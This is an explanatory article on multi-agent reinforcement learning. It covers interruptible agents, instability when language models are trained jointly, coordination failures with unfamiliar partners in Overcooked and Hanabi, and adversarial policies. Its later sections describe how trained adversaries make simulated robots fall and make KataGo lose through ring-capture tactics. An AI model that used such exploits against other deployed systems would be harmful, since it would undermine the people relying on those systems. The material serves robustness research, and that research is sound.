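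$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta_t\big) = P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t\big)$$

The need to explore conflicts with obedience, because θ should approach 1 and an agent that always obeys never explores. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that some schedules satisfy both. For example, the exploration rate can fall as c/log t while θ rises as 1 − c′/log t. These rates change very slowly. With c = 1, an agent would still choose randomly about 7% of the time after a million steps. The researchers designed the schedules for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

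Joint-action learners, which observe everyone's actions and store a value for each combination, also need a "neutral" learning rule, but little else. A rule is neutral if θ does not directly affect the update, and does not affect the experience once the state, the joint action and the current values are known. Q-learning meets this condition. Bob's car observes that Adam's car braked, and the next state and reward do not depend on whether Adam or the software did it. This applies only to the learned values. If Bob's car also predicted Adam's behaviour when choosing its action, the interruptions could again affect that choice through the prediction.

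For independent learners, the same conditions are not enough. The paper proves this with a game in which agents a and b each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if they match. Interruptions force a to play 0 and b to play 1. Suppose b currently prefers 1. When a plays 0, it scores only if b is not interrupted, explores, and happens to pick 0. The probability of that is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$$

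where ε is the exploration rate. With ε = 0.2, a scores 10% of the time if nobody interrupts b, but only 1% of the time if θ is 0.9. Agent a therefore learns a lower value for the same action in the same game, purely because someone is interrupting b.

To fix this, every agent receives a signal after each step indicating whether any agent was interrupted, and all of them discard the step if so. In the remaining steps of the matching game, b plays 0 with probability ε/2 regardless of θ. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this restores the property for independent learners in general. Bob's car would no longer learn from the slowdowns, so tailgating would bring it only the penalty.

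Pruning works only if the chance of an interruption depends on the current state and actions, not on what happens next. If an operator labelled steps as interrupted because they ended badly, the agents would learn that the bad state could never occur. Pruning also discards a lot of data. If ten agents are each interrupted independently in 10% of steps, only 35% of steps remain.

The example also has a safety problem, because Bob's car discards every step in which Adam brakes by hand and so gets no practice at following a car that someone brakes suddenly. The definition allows this, since it only requires that interruptions leave learning unchanged. Interruptions can still determine which states the agents visit most, and El Mhamdi and colleagues note that this may lead the agents to one equilibrium rather than another. Their proofs cover finite, fully observed environments in which agents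 store values in a table, and they expected neural networks to overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into.

### What current systems still get wrong

The same difficulties appear when language models train together. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained two models by reinforcement learning. The Engineer writes a harness, a program that tracks the task and guides the Solver, which carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, ALFWorld. When the two trained in long alternating phases, their success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

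To find out why, the researchers tested one saved harness with an earlier and a later version of the Solver.

| | No harness | Same saved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Solver | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later Solver | 48.0% | 31.0% |

The harness lowered the earlier Solver's score by 4 points and the later Solver's by 17, although the harness code was identical. So 13 points of the 47.5-point decline came from growing incompatibility between the harness and the Solver. The other 34.5 points remain when the harness is removed. Wu and colleagues suspect that training under bad guidance damaged the Solver, but this test can't establish that.

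In one task that illustrates the incompatibility, the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a bug, the harness failed to detect that the sponge was clean and kept sending the Solver back to clean it. The later Solver hit the 50-turn limit with this harness but finished in 14 turns without it. The earlier Solver had finished in 14 turns even with the faulty harness. The harness's program was the same in both cases, so the interference came from a change in how the Solver responded to it.

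Two of the fixes resemble those of 2017. Each critic receives the training version as an input, much like a fingerprint, and each stored attempt gets a weight, clipped to between 0.5 and 2, based on how likely the partner's current policy is to produce it. The researchers also normalised returns separately for the two models and gave the Solver extra updates. Keeping the Engineer frozen reached 90.5%, while training both models reached 88.5% without any of these four measures and 97.0% with all of them.

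Not all instability in joint training comes from changing partners, however. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, traced one cause to the way a popular algorithm, GRPO, scales rewards. It compares every agent's result with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the whole group of attempts. For an agent k whose own steps have mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, this scales the expected squared size of its updates by roughly

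$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose 80% of attempts succeed, but one agent is called mostly in attempts that are going badly, so only 30% of its steps come from successful ones. The factor is (0.21 + 0.25)/0.16, or about 2.9. Scaling each agent's rewards by its own statistics largely removed the spikes and raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on mathematics and 15.2 on search tasks. A bad training curve is therefore weak evidence of non-stationarity unless someone has ruled out causes such as reward scaling.

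Researchers are still working on both older problems in cooperative learning outside language models. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods such as QMIX, which calculate the team's value from the agents' individual values, still often settle on poorer joint actions. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists centralised critics, models of the other agents and modified replay among the existing remedies, along with newer methods for adapting quickly when a teammate's policy suddenly changes. Garrido-Merchán cautions that a centralised critic means the value estimate no longer averages over other agents' actions, but doesn't fix the moving target or the stale replay data.

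Many developers of language-model teams avoid the problem by training only one agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes this as the cheapest and most common arrangement. The lead agent learns to delegate to agents that stay frozen. Those agents therefore don't make its training non-stationary, but what it learns is fitted to them in particular.

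## Why does a policy that works with its training partners fail with others?

Agents that learn together can settle on habits that work only within their own group. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares equally far from each agent. They score only while they stand on different green squares. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair may learn the reverse. Both pairs do equally well, but if red from the first pair plays with blue from the second, both go up and neither scores.

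More training with the same partner doesn't help, because an agent that tries the other square on its own only loses points. Jha and colleagues point out that competitive games differ because an opponent keeps exploiting the agent's weaknesses, which forces it into new situations.

Another player's mistakes also do more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give an example in which an agent expects a human to choose perfectly. In the competitive version it expects 3 points and gets 7, because the human's mistake works in its favour. In the cooperative version it expects 8 and gets 1. They suggest that self-play produced such strong players of Go and similar games, even without humans in training, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent in these games. Competitive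 agents can still fail against new opponents, since adversarial policies (policies trained to make one particular agent fail) have defeated victims that had already beaten a range of opponents.

### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much policies depend on the partner they trained with. They ran the same two-player training several times and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random choices. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then let every player 1 play 100 episodes with every player 2 and recorded the average total reward of each pair. The resulting table is a joint policy correlation matrix. For three runs it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

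| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run 1** | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| **Player 1 from run 2** | 15 | 27 | 9 |
| **Player 1 from run 3** | 24 | 18 | 33 |

The pairs on the diagonal trained together. Their mean, D̄, is (30 + 27 + 33)/3 = 30. The other six pairs have never met, and their mean, Ō, is 99/6 = 16.5. The average proportional loss is

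$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D} = \frac{30 - 16.5}{30} = 0.45$$

On average, a policy in this example loses 45% of its reward when it plays with a partner from another run of the same training process. Scores vary widely among mixed pairs, with one scoring 24 and another only 9. The table grows quickly with more players. Four players and five runs give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, of which only five are teams that trained together.

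Lanctot and colleagues applied this to independent learners in three simple grid games. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, a player who hits the other twice with a light beam scores a point and sends the other back to a starting position. In gathering, the players collect apples. In pathfind, both players score when both have reached their destinations. The right half of the table shows the same games after a different kind of training, explained below.

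| Game (map) | Independent: together | Independent: mixed | Loss | Mixture: together | Mixture: mixed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag (small2) | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag (small3) | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag (small4) | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
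| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

The average rewards in the small3 row give losses of 60.7% and 13.1%, not 62.5% and 8.2%, though the conclusion is the same either way.

The loss was large even on the small2 map, where the players can see almost everything, and it grew on the larger maps, where they see a smaller share. Gathering and pathfind showed almost no loss, presumably because a player can do well in them without attending to the other. Laser tag is a slightly awkward test, because the total reward counts both players' hits and would also fall if unfamiliar players were harder to hit. Lanctot and colleagues published videos of mixed pairs, which they describe as showing miscoordination.

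### Training against a mixture of policies

An independent learner adapts to whatever its partner is doing at the moment. Lanctot and colleagues instead had each new policy learn against a mixture of earlier ones. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a policy that acts at random. It then repeats the following steps for each player:

1. Draw the other player's policy at random from a stored set, according to the current mixture, and train a new policy against these draws.
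2. Add the new policy to the player's own set.
3. Let the new combinations of policies play each other and record the rewards in a table.
4. Compute a new mixture from that table.

Several older methods are special cases of this approach. If the mixture contains only the other player's newest policy, which is still learning, the result is independent learning. If it gives all earlier policies equal weight, the result is fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues used mixtures that favour successful policies but give every policy a minimum probability, so a new policy still encounters older behaviour during training.

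Training each policy to completion before starting the next takes a long time, so for the grid games the researchers used a faster approximation, deep cognitive hierarchies, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. Each level learns against a mixture of the levels up to its own. Ten levels and two players require 20 training processes.

On the largest laser-tag map, this cut the loss from 71.7% to 15.0%. Mixed pairs scored 15.90 instead of 5.71, while pairs that trained together scored slightly less than before. Five levels did nearly as well as ten, with a loss of 15.6%, but with three levels the loss was 24.6%. In pathfind, where there was no real loss to reduce, the scores of pairs that trained together fell by 17%.

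The trained player is itself a mixture of policies, so Lanctot and colleagues also tested its top-level policy alone. Its losses on the three maps were 14.7%, 27.0% and 11.8%. They conclude that the mixture matters during play as well as in training. Their results support this on the two smaller maps, but on the largest map the single policy lost less than the mixture.

### When strangers share a habit

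A policy can have low losses and still be unable to adapt. In *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals*, Mohseni-Kabir, Isele and Fujimura (2019) trained simulated cars and robots whose paths cross. Each vehicle observes the others' positions and speeds, with some noise, but not their goals. The researchers ran training five times per method, then tested 20 pairs of vehicles from different runs.

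In a simple lane-change task, a standard method succeeded in 97.88% of episodes when the vehicles had trained together and 97.83% when they had not. The researchers attribute this to the bottom car having learned in every run to go first, whatever the top car did. All the top cars had learned to wait, so any pair was compatible. A top car from outside these runs that also went first would presumably cause a collision.

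When two robots had to cross an open space, the same method's success rate fell from 36.92% with training partners to 2.18% with partners from other runs. Much of this drop probably came from training runs that failed, not from incompatible partners. The average of 36.92% and its standard deviation of 45.22 would result if two runs succeeded about 92% of the time and three failed completely. Only 2 of the 20 mixed pairs would then combine robots from two successful runs. Even if those robots were perfectly compatible, the average across mixed pairs could easily be as low as 9%.

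The researchers' own method gives better evidence because it worked in every run. Each robot first learned to reach its goal alone. The researchers then froze that policy and trained a second network to adjust its actions when other robots were present. Success fell from 90.96% with familiar partners to 77.05% with unfamiliar ones in the same crossing task, and from 88.02% to 68.87% with three robots. So the robots still relied partly on their training partners, even though each had first learned to reach its goal alone.

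### Cooking with people

Most later experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built to test cooperation with humans. Two cooks share a kitchen, and both can see all of it. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network on half of the data to imitate human play, and used it as a training partner for one group of cooks. They trained a second imitator on the other half to serve as the test partner. They compared that group of cooks with others that had trained by self-play or in a population of three agents.

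The self-play and population cooks did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the human-like test partner, with whom they barely matched a cook that just imitated people. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the test partner was clumsy. But a cook trained with that partner did far better, so most of the drop came from the policies' habits.

The researchers then paired the cooks with 60 people. The human-trained cook scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because real people learned to work around the other cooks' habits. The researchers had removed 41 games, many of them because the person was mainly getting in the cook's way to see what would happen. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not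 quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Cooking agents trained in self-play interfered with their human partners. In one kitchen, the agents had learned to use only the top pot, so when a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

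*PopGen* (2026) pairs cooks with scripted partners that do only part of the job, and counts the wasted actions. One partner fills the pot with onions but never starts it or serves. With this partner, the self-play cook fetched 22.47 dishes per episode but served nothing, because it never started the pot either. With another partner that served soup but never fetched an onion, the same cook did almost nothing. The cook had learned to do only its share of the work, and it kept doing only that when its partner didn't do the rest.

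Training with a population of partners helps only if they differ in the ways that new partners will. Fictitious co-play trains a cook with many self-play agents, including copies saved early in their training, so the partners vary in skill and in their conventions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes such a cook working with a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. All the cook's training partners had wanted the soup with the highest reward, so it ignores the person's preference and adds onions, which makes a mixed soup that nobody ordered.

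### Testing unusual situations one at a time

Average scores can miss such failures if the situations that cause them are rare. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the unit test from software engineering. They put a cook in a situation where the right behaviour is obvious and checked whether it did the right thing within a time limit.

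Some tests concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others concern the partner, such as one that keeps trying to deliver its soup while the cook stands in the way. A third group requires memory. For example, the cook should take over the tasks of a partner that has stopped moving, but it can only tell that the partner has stopped from what happened earlier.

No cook trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The tests were not unreasonably hard. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests and, despite having practically no memory, 75% on the memory tests.

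Starting training episodes from situations in recorded human games improved the cooks' unit test scores, but their average reward with a varied set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen no reason to use this training. Training with more varied partners didn't always help. Populations of human imitators improved both measures, while populations of planning programs usually had no effect or made things worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners differed so much that the cooks couldn't learn to deal with all of them.

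### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

A cook may fail with a new partner because it ends up in situations it never practised, or because the partner means something different by the same action. Carroll and colleagues thought the first explanation was unlikely for their results, but didn't rule it out. Six years later, in *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that unfamiliar situations account for much of the problem.

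Ten cooks trained separately by self-play and were then scored with cooks from other training runs, which is called cross-play. Ten more trained in a different way. At intervals during training, the cooks played each other, and some of the situations that arose were saved. Each cook then went back to training with itself, but started from these situations. No cook ever learned with another cook, so they had no opportunity to agree on conventions. The table shows the three kitchens with a substantial gap, with losses calculated using the formula from Lanctot and colleagues.

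| Kitchen | Ordinary: with itself | Ordinary: cross-play | Loss | Wider starts: with itself | Wider starts: cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 55% | 269 | 198 | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 31% | 200 | 193 | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 64% | 184 | 140 | 24% |

Practice in more situations removed more than half of the loss in each kitchen. This tests the explanation more than it offers a remedy, because the researchers collected the situations from the same partners they later used for testing. Developers usually can't collect situations from partners nobody has encountered yet.

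Good cross-play scores are also weak evidence that a policy will work with a different kind of partner. In the simplest kitchen, Cramped Room, ordinary self-play cooks scored 259 when paired with themselves and 257 when paired with each other. But when Gessler and colleagues played there with cooks published by Carroll and colleagues, and left plates on several counters, some of those cooks stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion.

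To separate the two explanations more clearly, Gessler and colleagues describe a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal. He can always tell which animal it is from whether the number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on anything. But a Bob trained with an Alice who always used the same button fails when another Alice presses a different one. A Bob trained with random button presses scored perfectly with every Alice.

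They then designed kitchens in which wider practice isn't enough. Only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the other has to find out. Cooks trained in self-play invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. The signals meant nothing to new partners, and the cooks either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. In one kitchen, the average score fell from 154 with training partners to −55 with new ones, because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from more varied starting situations raised the cross-play score only to −17.

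### How a policy's own routine can mislead it

Even a situation that looks familiar can mislead a policy that has learned to rely on its own routine. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the other end. The signal is visible only at the start, so the agent should remember it. Once it has learned the best routes, however, it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. The agent can then work out the signal's colour from its own location, so it can forget the signal without losing reward.

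The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. The agent goes to the wrong goal because it treats its location as if it still showed the signal's colour. Both the location and the route are possible in the original maze, but the ice changed the connection between the location and the signal, which had existed only because the agent always walked the same way.

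The formal definition compares what the agent observes during its routine with what would happen if someone put it in the same place. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy uses. The policy π confounds it if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The operator "do" means setting Φ(s) from outside and allowing every state that shares this value, including states the policy never visits. In the maze, the agent gets +1 whenever its routine takes it to the green goal. If someone simply placed it there, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

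Suau and colleagues compared the learning algorithms PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, and DQN, which learns from a replay memory of past steps. PPO's performance with the ice improved at first, then got worse as the agent committed to a single route. DQN kept choosing correctly when its memory held 100,000 steps but got worse when it held only 10,000. Old experience can therefore help an agent keep using cues it would otherwise stop using, even though it also misleads the agent about a changing partner.

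Random actions also helped. When the researchers replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones during training, its performance with the ice no longer declined. The same kind of noise wasn't enough in another maze, where the agent has to remember whether it has picked up a key.

All these experiments involve a single agent, so we can only infer that a new partner can have the same effect as the ice. The inference seems reasonable because a partner that blocks the usual corridor also forces an agent onto a different route, and Hammond and colleagues list other agents among the sources of distribution shift. A regular partner might also add misleading cues. For example, if one cook always turns towards the dishes when the soup is ready, the other could learn to watch the cook instead of the pot. The improvement that Gessler and colleagues got from more varied starting situations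 fits this explanation, but a lack of practice would explain it equally well.

### How much of the gap remains?

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a self-play cook in many different kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues did this in 2025, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their cooks trained only with themselves but worked better with people than did cooks trained with varied partners in one kitchen. In the game with two green squares, agents trained this way scored 0.931 with strangers on a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 scored by a player that always responds perfectly.

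Varied environments don't always prevent incompatible habits, however. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the method in a game where two agents must meet on the same goal. It worked well with new goal locations but less well with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as their own method, which trains an agent with many partners across many environments and has it predict what will happen next. When 73 people played Overcooked with agents from six methods, their own method scored highest and received the best ratings for adaptability.

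The largest recent improvement comes from programs written by language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program that would cooperate well with independently written partners. Each model could test its program only with copies of itself and had two hours to improve it. The finished program ran without the model. The table shows the kitchens with hidden recipes.

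| How a cook can learn the recipe | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Best of four earlier methods: cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: with itself | Claude Fable 5.1: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooking (simple) | 172 | 36 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Partner's cooking (wide) | 195 | 40 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
| A button, at a cost (simple) | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
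| A button, at a cost (ring) | 164 | −12 | 6 | 158 | 130 |
| Feedback after delivery (simple) | 145 | −81 | 6 | 174 | 172 |
| Feedback after delivery (wide) | 194 | −30 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

The loss is now between 0% and 6% in five of the six kitchens and 18% in the other. Other models were less consistent. For example, the scores of Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120 in the last kitchen. Programs by different models also worked together better than the earlier methods did in cross-play.

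These models were trained on similar text, which may help their programs choose compatible strategies. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and still beat every earlier method in the table. The instructions also mattered, since the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play when Chirra and colleagues told them to maximise the score with copies of themselves.

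Agents that score well in cross-play with others trained by the same method may still do poorly with other partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports large drops for several methods when their agents meet partners trained by a different method. An extreme example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, a self-play method that encourages random choices scored 24.48 with itself and 24.43 in cross-play, but 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions.

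The programs written by language models did much better than established methods with the convention bot, but worse when paired with themselves. Chirra and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They had a language model write a program from a description of the human conventions, then rewarded a neural network for imitating that program while the network learned by self-play. The best version scored 24.28 with itself, 21.97 with the convention bot and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games. That last score is about 9% below the 23.80 those bots score with each other. No people took part in these tests, and Chirra and colleagues caution that the results are not evidence of safe or effective cooperation with humans in the real world.

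## Can an agent make another fail merely by how it behaves?

The partners in the cooking and driving experiments caused failures by accident. Researchers can also train an agent to cause them deliberately, by rewarding it whenever one particular agent, the victim, fails. The trained agent's policy, called an adversarial policy, acts in the shared environment like any other participant and can't alter the victim's software or sensors.

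Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* to find out whether an agent's actions alone could make another agent's well-trained policy fail. Earlier attacks had mostly altered the victim's input directly, for example by adding noise to an image, but an outsider can rarely do this. A pedestrian can walk into view of a self-driving car's camera but can't change arbitrary pixels in its images.

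### One learner and a frozen victim

The victims were simulated robots that another research team had trained for two-player games. They had trained in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each robot observed the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

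Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's policy, as developers of safety-critical systems commonly do after validating a model. This makes the adversary's task much easier because its opponent doesn't keep changing, as it would in joint training. The adversary has an ordinary single-agent problem, which a standard algorithm can solve by playing against the victim, without access to the victim's network. Freezing a policy prevents new faults from developing, but an adversary can still find the existing ones.

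The adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker, which had trained by self-play, won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the adversary didn't stand up either.

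In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did. So some victims were much easier to defeat this way than others, even though they had trained for the same game.

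### Hiding the adversary from the victim

Gleave and colleagues used masking to test whether the adversary's body or the sight of it made the runner fail. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's observation with fixed values from a typical starting position. The adversary moved as before, and the runner's network was the same. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner observes the blocker | Masked runner |
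|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

The masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Masking would not have helped if the adversary had been physically blocking the runner, so the unmasked runner loses because of how its policy responds to what it observes.

Against the normal blocker, masking made the runner lose more often, because a runner that can't see a blocker can't dodge it. The runner therefore had a good reason to learn to use this part of its input. If a fraction q of all blockers are adversarial, the normal runner loses 47 + 39q percent of its games and the masked runner loses 78 − 77q percent, so masking reduces losses only if q is above about 27%.

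Gleave and colleagues contrast this with an ideal reasoner, whose expected result never gets worse with extra information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner has learned what to do with this information only against opponents that try to block it in the usual way.

### Why unfamiliarity is not enough

The blocker lying in a heap had found particular positions or movements that make the runner fall. Its behaviour is presumably unlike anything the runner met in training, but strange behaviour alone doesn't have this effect. Gleave and colleagues tested an opponent that acted at random and one that applied no force to its joints, and both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. The one that applied no force must also have collapsed, so a body on the ground isn't enough to make the runner fall.

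In Kick and Defend, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games. Some of those wins may have come from ordinary missed shots, since the goalkeeper wins whenever the ball doesn't go in. At least in this game, then, an adversary's high win rate is weaker evidence that it discovered a particular weakness.

The researchers also built a statistical model of the activations, or internal values, in the victims' networks during matches against one normal opponent. They then measured how likely the activations from other matches were under this model. Adversaries produced the least likely activations, but the random opponent's were only slightly more likely, even though it almost never won in two of the games. In Sumo Humans, even some normal opponents produced activations as unusual as the random opponent's. An alarm that responded to unusual activations would detect the adversary, but it would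 also go off for many harmless, unfamiliar opponents.

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether an adversary wins more often when it controls more of what the victim observes. In the sumo game with human-like robots, 24 of the numbers that the victim observes describe the adversary's joints. In the version with four-legged "ants", only 15 do, and the adversary won far less often. They had expected this because an adversary that controls more numbers can search more combinations for a harmful one. But a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple. A cleaner test would keep the same robot and hide some of the adversary's joints from the victim.

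The results are consistent with self-play leaving large gaps in the runner's training. The runner practised against blockers that were learning to block, and nothing corrected its responses to opponents whose bodies were in other positions. Most of those responses are good enough, as the results against the random opponent show. Training an adversary is a way to search for the responses that fail, and even a small error can make the runner lose, because one badly timed step can end in a fall.

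### Retraining the victim

As a defence, the researchers trained the runner further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% (86% in some parts of the paper) to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. When they trained it against both opponents, it resisted the adversary about as well but lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, up from 48%.

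Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. Their method was new: they lay where the runner would trip over them. Masking would presumably not prevent this, since a runner has to see an obstacle to step over it. The researchers saw the change in method as a sign of partial success, because confusing poses no longer worked on the retrained runners and an adversary had to obstruct them physically.

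### A ring of stones in Go

The simulated robots were the best available for these games, but their running was not superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger victim, the Go program KataGo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of search steps per move, or visits, determines how far it looks ahead.

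A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When KataGo was given a simple rule against passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

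A second adversary, trained against the protected version, was much harder to stop. It used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

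The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo is over 99% confident of winning for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Several simple hand-written strategies failed against the protected version of KataGo, so odd play alone doesn't cause the blunder. However, one of them won almost half its games as white against the unprotected version.

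One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the approach from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent.

### Why the program misjudges the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. A network may learn to judge whether a group is safe by doing something like walking along the stones in every direction and adding up the liberties until it reaches the ends. Because a ring has no ends, the network would keep going round and count the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties might look as safe as a group with twelve or eighteen. Wu estimates that this simple method works on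 more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so those games provide very little training signal for a better one.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the network's activations. They compared a position containing a ring with one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the activations in the same places. These results link the error to the ring but don't confirm that the network counts liberties twice. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

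Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have beaten both by using rings. All these programs have convolutional networks, in which information spreads across the board from neighbour to neighbour. To test whether convolution was the cause, the researchers built a program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. According to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it was vulnerable too, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Scientific American reports that a new adversary won 78% of games against the transformer program.

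KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The existing adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again with rings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes newer ring attacks that beat later versions of KataGo.

### Is this the same mechanism?

Both players in Go see the whole board, so the adversary can't exploit hidden information. It also can't win by distracting KataGo while posing no threat. The runner fell because it reacted to a body on the ground that it should have ignored, whereas KataGo loses because it reacts too late to a real threat to its ring of stones.

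For the same reason, masking has no useful equivalent in Go. The opponent's stones are part of the problem KataGo has to solve, so hiding them would also hide the threat. Changing one stone to break the ring is the closest equivalent, because it leaves nearly everything else in place.

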